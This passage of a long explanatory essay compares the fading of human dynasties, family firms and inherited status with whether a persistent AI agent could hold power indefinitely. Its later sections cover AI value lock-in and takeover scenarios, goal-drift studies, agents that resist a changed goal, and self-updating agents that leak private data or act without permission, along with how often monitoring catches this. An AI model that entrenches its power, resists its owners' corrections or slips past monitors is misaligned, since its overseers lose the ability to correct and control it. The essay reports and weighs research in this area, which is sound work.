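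The estimate for constrained rulers is less reliable than the main result because inbreeding only weakly predicts differences in their ability. Taken literally, it implies that constrained rulers who were more inbred gained territory, which is more likely to be chance than a benefit of inbreeding. But Ottinger and Voigtländer found the same pattern when they measured constraints by how often parliaments met. Apparently, a family could keep its crown under an heir of low ability with little harm to the state, as long as the heir didn't have much power.

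### Economic growth under hereditary rulers

Hereditary rule may also give leaders a reason to govern well. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, compared economic growth under about 2,100 national leaders between 1874 and 2004. They called a leader hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country, which was true of 6.4% of the leaders. Hereditary leaders stayed in office more than twice as long as others and were less likely to have gone to college.

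| Limits on the leader's power | Average annual growth under hereditary leaders | Under other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.92% | 0.89% |
| Strong | 1.50% | 1.94% |

Where limits on a leader's power are strong, the difference in economic growth between hereditary and other leaders is too small to distinguish from zero. Where limits are weak, growth is about 1 percentage point a year higher under hereditary leaders, and 1.8 points higher when Besley and Reynal-Querol compare leaders of the same country and allow for worldwide trends.

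Their explanation resembles George's for Indian politicians who have sons, except that the army, the nobles or the party take the place of voters. If these groups will accept a ruler's child only after years of good government, the ruler has a reason to govern well. Courts and legislatures can also make a leader govern well, and where they are strong, the hope of a family succession does not improve government further.

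Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against reading their results as cause and effect. One reason for caution is that, in their data, hereditary rule was more likely to end after slow growth. When average growth over the previous five years was 1 percentage point lower, the chance that hereditary rule would end in a given year was 2.6 percentage points higher, compared with a usual chance of 4.7%. They take this as a sign that elites hold ruling families accountable for growth. But it also means families tend to stay in power where growth is good for other reasons, such as high oil prices, which makes hereditary rule look better for growth than it is.

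The advantage of hereditary leaders also depends on whom they are compared with. Where limits on leaders' power were weak, many leaders with no family claim took power through a coup or civil war, and the disorder around them could slow growth however well they governed. In that case, hereditary leaders would owe their advantage to an orderly transfer of power, as Kokkonen and Sundell's work suggests, rather than to a wish to impress the people who will choose the next ruler. Evidence that hereditary leaders chose better policies is limited. They did better on protecting property and contracts and on infrastructure, but Besley and Reynal-Querol found no significant effects on a range of other policies.

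These results are consistent with the study of monarchs. Hereditary rulers could do better on average than men who seized power, even if the bad ones did great damage. In both studies, who ruled stopped mattering when other institutions could restrain the ruler.

If the 4.7% risk stayed the same every year, half of all modern spells of hereditary rule would end within about 15 years. This rough estimate exaggerates how fragile ruling families are, because the 4.7% includes elected heirs in democracies, who leave office routinely.

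### Whether time in office helps relatives win it

Elected politicians can't bequeath their seats, but holding office may still help their relatives get elected. This effect is hard to isolate because the talent or wealth that keeps a politician in office may also help the next generation. To address this, Dal Bó and colleagues compared members of the United States House of Representatives who narrowly won their first attempt at re-election with those who narrowly lost. The two groups were alike in age, education, occupation and most other respects.

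Of the members of Congress who won re-election by less than 2.5% of the vote, 8.2% later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 3.6% of those who lost by less than that. The sample left out members who already had a relative who had served, so these are mostly cases of a dynasty starting to form. Because some of the losers later returned to Congress, the gap understates the effect of a longer career. After adjusting for this and using a wider range of elections, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that serving more than one term raised the chance of a relative later entering Congress by about 6 percentage points, roughly doubling it.

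The simple comparison is based on few families. There were 267 narrow winners and 253 narrow losers, so the percentages correspond to about 22 of the winners and 9 of the losers. The gap is statistically significant, but the true gap could easily be half as large or 50 percent larger.

Rossi used an even stronger natural experiment in Argentina. When democracy returned in 1983, a random draw gave some legislators longer terms than others, and those with longer terms were more likely to have a relative in a later Congress.

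In *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons*, Van Coppenolle (2017) repeated the American test on British elections from 1837 to 1910 and found no effect. MPs who narrowly won their first re-election were as likely to have a relative follow them as those who narrowly lost. She suggests that established families already dominated politics and left little room for newcomers to start dynasties. But her estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so she could have missed an effect as large as the American one. She also cites a study that found no effect in Norway, where its researchers thought parties matter more than individual candidates.

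Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that "power begets power", and politicians' relatives are indeed much more likely to enter Congress than other people, whose chance is tiny. But most political families don't keep their power. More than nine in ten narrow winners had no relative follow them. Members from dynasties were about 8 points more likely than others to have a relative enter later, but their chance was still only roughly 15%. If each successor had the same 15% chance of being followed by a relative, only about one dynasty in 300 would add three more generations.

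The Breckinridges were one of a few unusually successful political families, with 17 members in the US Congress between 1789 and 1978. Overall, the share of members who came from dynasties fell from 11% before 1859 to 7% after 1966. The decline was much steeper in Britain, where almost half of the members of parliament in the 1830s were starting or continuing a dynasty, but very few were by the end of the twentieth century.

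### How long firms stay in the family

"Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three generations" is an American saying about family fortunes, with versions in Lancashire and China. People who quote it often add that only 13% of family firms survive to the third generation, a figure from Ward's *Keeping the Family Business Healthy* (1987).

Ward took 200 established manufacturers operating in Illinois in 1924 and looked for them again in 1984. About 20% still existed as independent companies, and 13% still belonged to the same family. The study covered only one industry in one American state and did not measure the families' wealth. Sixty years also corresponds only roughly to three generations, since one family may change leaders once in that time and another four times.

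A loss of 87% over sixty years amounts to about 3.3% a year, and those years included the Great Depression and a world war. Ward had no matching group of firms without a controlling family, so his figures cannot establish that family control was the problem. Baron and Lachenauer (2021), in *Do Most Family Businesses Really Fail by the Third Generation?*, point out that companies listed on the stock market typically last only about 15 years. That comparison is also imperfect, because many listed companies disappear when another company buys them.

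The same objection applies to family firms. A family that sells its business for a large sum loses control of the firm but may be richer than ever. If the buyer absorbs the business, it disappears from the records just as a bankrupt one would. If families gave up control at 30% of hand-offs, as in Norway, only 34% of firms would still belong to the same family after three hand-offs (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even if no firm ever failed.

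Ward's figures support the claim that most families eventually stop controlling a particular company, but they are not evidence that heirs ruin companies or that families become poor. Researchers have to follow the families' wealth and status to test those claims.

### How quickly an advantage fades

Suppose each generation keeps a fixed share, r, of the previous generation's advantage over the average person. After three hand-offs, the family has r × r × r of the original advantage. Small differences in r therefore have large effects over many generations.

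| Share kept at each hand-off (r) | Left after 1 hand-off | After 3 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 6% | 0.01% | almost nothing |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 42% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 61% | 20% | 4% |

The economist Gregory Clark argues that families keep about 0.75 of their social status each generation. The saying about three generations would be about right if the figure were 0.4, which Caselli and Gennaioli use for talent. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), Clark and his collaborators followed surnames instead of individual families. They chose surnames that were once unusually common among the elite, such as those of Swedish nobles or of students at Oxford and Cambridge centuries ago. They then measured how quickly these names became ordinary, for example by counting how many doctors or students had them in each later generation.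 This happened slowly in every country they studied, from England and Sweden to India and China.

Studies that simply compare fathers with sons find much less persistence. Stone Centre's *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* puts the persistence of earnings between less than 0.2 in Scandinavia and almost 0.5 in Italy, Britain and the United States. Clark explains the gap by arguing that a person's income is a poor measure of the family's underlying standing. A professor may earn less than a plumber, and a talented person may have bad luck.

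Suppose the correlation between fathers' and sons' underlying standing is 0.75, but standing explains only 60% of the variation in income, and the rest comes from luck and personal choices that children don't inherit. The correlation between fathers' and sons' incomes would then be 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, close to what ordinary studies find in less mobile countries. Between great-grandfathers and great-grandsons, it would be 0.6 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.25, whereas cubing the father-son income correlation would predict only 0.09. Averaging the incomes of everyone with the same surname cancels out most of the luck, so surname averages could show the slower decline.

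The same applies to the founder in the earlier example, whose result of 3 was half luck. If r is 0.75, the expected results of his son, grandson and great-grandson are about 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6. The first drop is by far the largest, even though the family loses its real advantage slowly.

Clark's critics accept that ordinary studies understate persistence, but many think his estimate of 0.75 is too high. *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* (Torche and Corvalan, 2018) shows that surname averages measure persistence between groups, which can differ from persistence between parents and their children. People with the same surname may share an ethnic background, a religion or a home region. If employers discriminate against one group for a century, its surnames will stay near the bottom even if families within the group rise and fall quickly.

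Other researchers have tried to remove the effect of luck without using surnames. Vosters (2018), in *Is the Simple Law of Mobility Really a Law?*, combined several measures of parents' status in American data. If Clark was right, this should have brought the estimate close to 0.75, but the estimate rose only slightly. Braun and Stuhler (2018), in *The Transmission of Inequality Across Multiple Generations*, studied German families over several generations and found an underlying persistence of about 0.6. At that rate, 22% of an advantage would remain after three hand-offs, about half of what Clark's figure implies.

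Clark also thinks that families mainly pass on ability, which he calls "social competence". The evidence from companies makes this hard to accept, at least for managerial ability. If managerial talent passed on at 0.75, the founder's son in the example would be about as able as the best of ten outsiders, and choosing him would do the company little or no harm. Heirs' weak results in Denmark and the United States are easier to explain if talent fades faster than money, education and connections. A family could then keep much of its position for several generations after losing most of the founder's talent.

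### Florentine families after six centuries

The longest record comes from Florence, where tax officials listed residents and their finances in 1427. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched these residents by surname with taxpayers in the city in 2011. They found that the earnings of the two groups were still related, with an elasticity of about 0.04, and that the link was stronger for real wealth.

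An elasticity of 0.04 is small. If one family's ancestors earned ten times as much as another's in 1427, its descendants would earn about 10% more today. Still, it is surprising that any trace remains after six centuries, or about 20 generations. An advantage that halved each generation would have shrunk to about a millionth of its original size. For 4% to remain, each generation would have had to keep about 85% of the previous generation's advantage. Barone and Mocetti describe the persistence as much higher than traditional models predict.

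A typical Florentine family may not have kept 85% of its advantage at each hand-off, because a small part of an advantage can last far longer than the rest. Suppose families keep 95% of one-tenth of it, perhaps land or a place in a closed profession, at each hand-off, and 40% of the other nine-tenths. After one hand-off, 46% of the total is left, about what ordinary father-son studies find in Italy. After three, 14% is left, and after twenty, almost 4%, nearly all of it from the part that fades slowly. The ordinary estimates and the Florentine one could therefore both be right, and neither would be a good guide to what happens over three or four generations.

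Barone and Mocetti's other results fit this pattern. In their VoxEU article *What's your (sur)name?*, they report that status persisted especially at the top of the economic ladder. Families also tended to stay in certain elite professions, which they link to how people enter those professions.

Matching people by surname is imperfect because two people with the same surname may not be related. Such mismatches would usually make the link between 1427 and 2011 look weaker than it was. The data also leave out families that died out or left the city. If the families that fell furthest were the most likely to disappear, the data would overstate how well fortunes last.

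## Whether a persistent AI agent would avoid these losses

Some writers on AI think we can learn little from the limits on human power about how long an AI system could hold power, because an AI system need not die. The argument has three steps when applied to founders and heirs.

1. Death limits human power, because people who hold power eventually have to pass it on, and they lose something when they do.
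2. A persistent AI agent would never have to hand over its power.
3. The limits seen in human history are therefore weak evidence about how much power such an agent could gain, or how long it could keep it.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues for the first step in the case of totalitarian governments. The other two steps come from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* and the philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025).

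All of them worry mainly that successors will want something different, not that they will be worse at the job. Khrushchev eased Stalin's terror by choice, not because he was less able. The idea that heirs' weaker performance also limits power is an inference from the studies of companies and politicians. It is the weakest part of the argument, since Indian heirs kept winning seats while performing worse, and French kings passed on the crown for eight centuries.

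The third step responds to the expectation that the future will be as changeable as the past. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, in which the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have destabilised states (foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion) and argue that each could disappear. This shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee more of it, but it doesn't show that upheaval will stop.

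The AI in these arguments does not exist yet. Finnveden and colleagues assume systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They claim only that such systems would make extremely stable institutions possible, not that anyone will build them.

### How much rulers' deaths have mattered

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He notes, in extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), that Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao died. He concludes that "succession is the key to longevity", and that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession.

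One reader of the extracts commented that dynasties had always suffered from regression toward the mean, and that human cloning might prevent this. Exact copies of an AI agent would prevent it more completely, because they would keep what the original had learned, while a human clone shares only the founder's genes.

A ruler's death gives a regime a chance to change, for better or worse. In another post on Econlib, Caplan calls China "amazingly lucky" to get the pragmatic Deng Xiaoping instead of a second Maoist fanatic. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice, and the country is still a dictatorship.

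Ageing also seems to have little effect on how long the typical dictator stays in power. In the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg described using records of political leaders to estimate how long authoritarian rulers would last if they did not age. They stayed in power for about 12 years on average, and he estimated that without ageing they would have stayed only four years longer. He said that few dictators die at home in bed and most are brought down by the people around them.

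Caplan, by contrast, gives an ageless Stalin an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. If ageless rulers last 16 years on average and face the same risk of losing power every year, that risk is about 6%. Stalin would then have had less than a 2% chance of lasting the 65 years from his actual death to 2018. For an 80% chance, his risk would have to be about 0.3% a year.

The two views are easier to reconcile than these numbers suggest. Sandberg found that the risk of losing power falls once a ruler has got rid of his competitors, and Stalin had done that by the 1930s. So ageing could matter little for the average dictator but a great deal for the few who are secure. Those few matter most here because an argument about very long-lasting power concerns exceptional cases.

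Death rarely ends a democratic leader's time in office. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He argues that democratic institutions force regular turnover. An election or a term limit could remove an ageless leader just as well as a mortal one, if somebody could still enforce it.

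### What copying can preserve

MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of values and power. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

Finnveden and colleagues point out, however, that copies of one human mind could come into conflict, because people's goals are partly about themselves and each copy might pursue its own happiness. Copies of Stalin, for example, would each want to be the ruler. The researchers think purpose-built AI would be easier to direct towards a single shared goal than a copied human mind.

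Digital copying can be almost perfect. If random damage gives each stored copy of a piece of data a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies reduces the chance of an error to about 1 in 3,400, and a vote among five reduces it to about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in a building at once, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping copies in many different places. Computers can protect their calculations in a similar way, by running each part several times and using the most common answer.

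A family's advantage shrinks at each hand-off, but the thousandth exact copy of an AI agent would be as capable as the original.

But error correction protects only against accidental damage. Finnveden and colleagues concede that an agent has to learn about the world to act in it, and that learning might change its values even if the computer makes no mistakes. People seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which experience can alter. If AI agents do the same, nobody can be confident that new experiences would never cause value drift.

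Their main remedy is to go back to an earlier version. An institution could save its AI system in the original state and start a fresh copy for each important decision. It could brief several copies differently to check that the answer did not depend on how it presented the facts. Systems doing routine work could return frequently to a tested state. Those that needed long experience could keep it, while less experienced copies checked that they did nothing catastrophic.

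Resetting an agent brings back one of the losses that persistence was supposed to prevent. The fresh copy has the agent's original values and ability, but none of what the agent learned on the job. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution can't act competently if it constantly resets every system, so it has to balance the loss of knowledge against the risk of value drift. A very cautious institution could avoid the choice by halting technological and social change, so that its agents had little new to learn, but only if it had enough power to stop everyone else from changing too.

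### Which of the heirs' losses would remain

Half of the founder's result in the earlier example came from luck, and an AI agent's luck would not last either. An exact copy of the agent would avoid only the further decline that comes from inheriting talent imperfectly.

AI developers can tell talent from luck by running the same agent many times from the same starting point. If talent and luck account for equal shares of the variation in results from a single trial, talent accounts for 90% of the variation in agents' average results over nine independent trials. Repeated trials would help developers choose a good agent, but not judge one that had already built a dominant company, since nobody can rerun the years in which it did so.

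Keeping the same AI agent forever avoids having to choose among the founder's children, but it worsens small-pool selection in another way, because the pool shrinks to one. In the earlier example, the best of a hundred outsiders was more talented than the founder, and an old agent may face much stronger competition than that if newer agents keep improving. It could become the wrong choice within a few years even if it lost none of its ability.

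Inherited wealth should not make an AI agent work less. The Carnegie conjecture depends on people preferring leisure to work once they can afford it, and there is no obvious reason to build an agent with that preference.

Moral hazard is harder to judge. An agent with copies in many places would be even harder to remove than an heir with a majority of the votes. If it wholeheartedly pursued its owners' goal, it would not slacken just because its position was safe. It might even work harder than a mortal leader, since effort fades near the end of a career in George's model, and a persistent agent's career has no end. But if its goal were wrong, or it were bad at the job, protection from removal would make the damage last longer, and its tenure would not end with death as a protected heir's does.

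Persistence would help most with tacit knowledge. An agent that kept running would not have to teach a successor which customers pay late, and a full copy would include its memories. Personal trust might carry over less easily. A bank that trusted an agent might also trust an exact copy, or it might worry that someone had altered the copy.

Such an agent might also have the patience that researchers attribute to heirs, and it could promise its workers job security for even longer than French heirs can. MacAskill thinks two countries might rely on AI systems to enforce a treaty between them. People would have little reason to trust the agent's promises, though, if its values could drift or its owners could reset it.

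### Agents that stay too long

Investors' relief when old founders died suggests that keeping a good leader can be a mistake. An AI agent would not age, but long service seemed to matter as well as age. The agent could also keep using methods that no longer worked while nobody was able to remove it.

Owners could update the agent's methods and leave its goals alone. That is the right approach if the two can be separated cleanly, but Finnveden and colleagues say it is uncertain whether they can be. If they can't, owners must choose between an agent that never changes and will fall behind, and one that adapts but whose goals may change.

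Sandberg worries more about universities than about dictatorships, because a professor who never aged could keep getting better at academic politics and hold on to his post forever. He cites the saying that science advances one funeral at a time, although he calls the evidence for it mixed. He proposes term limits, perhaps of a century in the same job. MacAskill applies the saying to morality, and fears that people who can design the next generation's values will preserve the mistakes of their own time.

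### Whether today's agents keep their goals

Researchers have begun to measure "goal drift" in AI agents that use language models for long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then showed it news and emails that favoured the opposite goal. All four drifted to some extent. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1, models with an ordinary instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the instruction was more forceful, and the best agent then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 75,000 words.

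Newer models did much better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found essentially no drift over 30 rounds of trading in any model except GPT-4o-mini, an old model included for comparison.

But the newer models often failed when they took over from a weaker model. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and told them to continue it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting. In a harder test, where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across these tests.

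This is the closest AI counterpart to a bad hand-off, and it complicates the plan of returning to a trusted copy. The copy has to learn about the situation, and records left by an agent that has drifted could mislead it. Briefing several copies differently might help, but not if all the briefings came from the same bad records. The problem also depends on the task. In a simulated hospital emergency room, most of the models recovered fully after taking over.

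An agent can have just as much trouble departing from its own past goals. When Menon and colleagues replaced a model's goal with the opposite one partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Such an agent might seem admirably stable, but its owners could have trouble correcting it.

The most recent results come from much longer tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built complete video games, which typically took several hours and around a thousand calls to the model. A language model reviewed samples of each agent's work and judged that 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, 100% of GPT-6 Astra's and 96.1% of Kimi K3's still served the task, with no sign of a decline towards the end. In most of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke rules about how to work, such as by writing code when it should only have been planning.

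These are good results, but the runs lasted only a few hours and nobody was trying to change the agents' goals. Suppose researchers watched 300 eight-hour runs and saw no lasting change of goal in any. The true risk could still be as high as 1% per run. An agent working continuously would complete almost 1,100 such runs in a year, and at that risk its goal would almost certainly have changed by the end of the year. The test could not rule this out, though it would not show that it was likely.

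Long runs can also fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes an earlier test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. The models made a profit in most runs, but each had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. An average over many successful runs would therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will perform if it gets only one run.

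*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the existing measures of drift as early and not standardised, partly because drift is hard to tell from sensible adaptation. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, departed from its original plan in about 9% of its late work on large games, but nearly all of that work still served the goal.

Developers keep replacing the models in these studies, so the models are not persistent agents in the sense required for the argument. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.1 in March 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol by November.

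### Agents that learn from experience

It is easier for an agent to stay on one task than to stay the same through years of learning. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. The researchers gave the agents, which worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, ordinary tasks to learn from. They then tested whether the agents would reveal private information, act without permission, invent facts or apply a rule where it didn't belong.

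| | Agents that had updated themselves | Agents that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Safety failures in every version of the tests tried (3,435 attempts each) | 32% | 24% |
| Safety failures in the final tests (720 each) | 44% | 0% |
| Tasks completed in the final tests | 47% | 36% |

The gap between 44% and 0% is misleading because the researchers searched for tests that the updated agent would fail and the other would pass. The 8-point gap across all attempts is a fairer comparison, but it also comes from tasks rewritten to expose failures, so it doesn't measure how often failures would happen in normal use.

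The failures came from lessons that had been useful earlier. One agent built itself a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. The agents that did not learn were safer but completed fewer tasks, which fits the trade-off that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

Das and colleagues also tried a simple form of supervision, in which other AI systems read one model's reasoning before it acted. This monitoring caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked worst when the fault lay inside a tool, because the agent's reasoning could then look harmless. Better supervisors may catch more, but missing more than a quarter of harmful outputs would be too many for an institution meant to last for centuries.

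Other studies found similar problems. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues stored personal preferences, such as a wish to save money, in agents' memories. In scenarios designed to expose the problem, these preferences affected decisions to which they did not apply in all eight models tested. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training did not fully restore their safety.

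*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents often got worse at things they had already mastered as they learned new ones. An agent kept running for decades might therefore lose some of the founder's knowledge even if no successor ever takes over.

Most of these studies measured changes in an agent's behaviour, not in its ultimate goals. An agent can handle private data badly even if its goals haven't changed. But its owners would have trouble telling whether they had, and the damage might be the same either way.

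### Institutions that already outlive their leaders

Companies and states have long survived the deaths of their leaders by appointing new ones. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that many human regimes are quite stable, even though the people who run them have their own goals. MacAskill mentions the founders of the United States, whose liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for about 250 years. If successive officials can keep an institution going for centuries, death limits power less than the argument assumes.

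Families in the company studies could also have avoided much of the loss under heirs without an immortal founder, because that loss came from choosing a relative to take over. Young start-ups that lost their founder are the main exception.

MacAskill could reply that institutions preserve themselves better than they preserve their founders' wishes. American judges still argue about what the framers of the Constitution meant. He suggests that having a saved copy of an AI system would be like being able to call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them. Persistence would then do more to keep an institution faithful to its original purpose than to make it last longer.

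### Rivals and laws

Death is only one limit on powerful people. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it, and an emperor who never died might not have saved it. Founders also face competitors, courts and shareholders. These limits don't depend on the founder being mortal, so the history of how they have constrained founders is still useful evidence about AI agents.

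Finnveden and colleagues answer that AI could also weaken some of these limits. Many rulers have fallen because soldiers or officials turned against them, but a ruler whose army and police consisted of loyal AI systems would not have that problem. Sandberg's finding that most dictators fall to the people around them would then be a poor guide. But this reply depends on the AI systems being loyal, which is different from being persistent. Mortal rulers with loyal AI systems would have the same protection from coups, and persistent agents without such systems could still overthrow one another.

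Finnveden and colleagues deal with foreign rivals by assuming that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. MacAskill describes a gradual route, in which a government that was secure for ten years could use them to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to an earlier book of MacAskill's, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that any one power could both keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI system improving itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, and he is sceptical of that too.

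Without such dominance, a persistent agent would have to compete with other agents, some of them newer and better. It would be like a founder who never ages but whose industry keeps changing and whose rivals can hire anyone they like.
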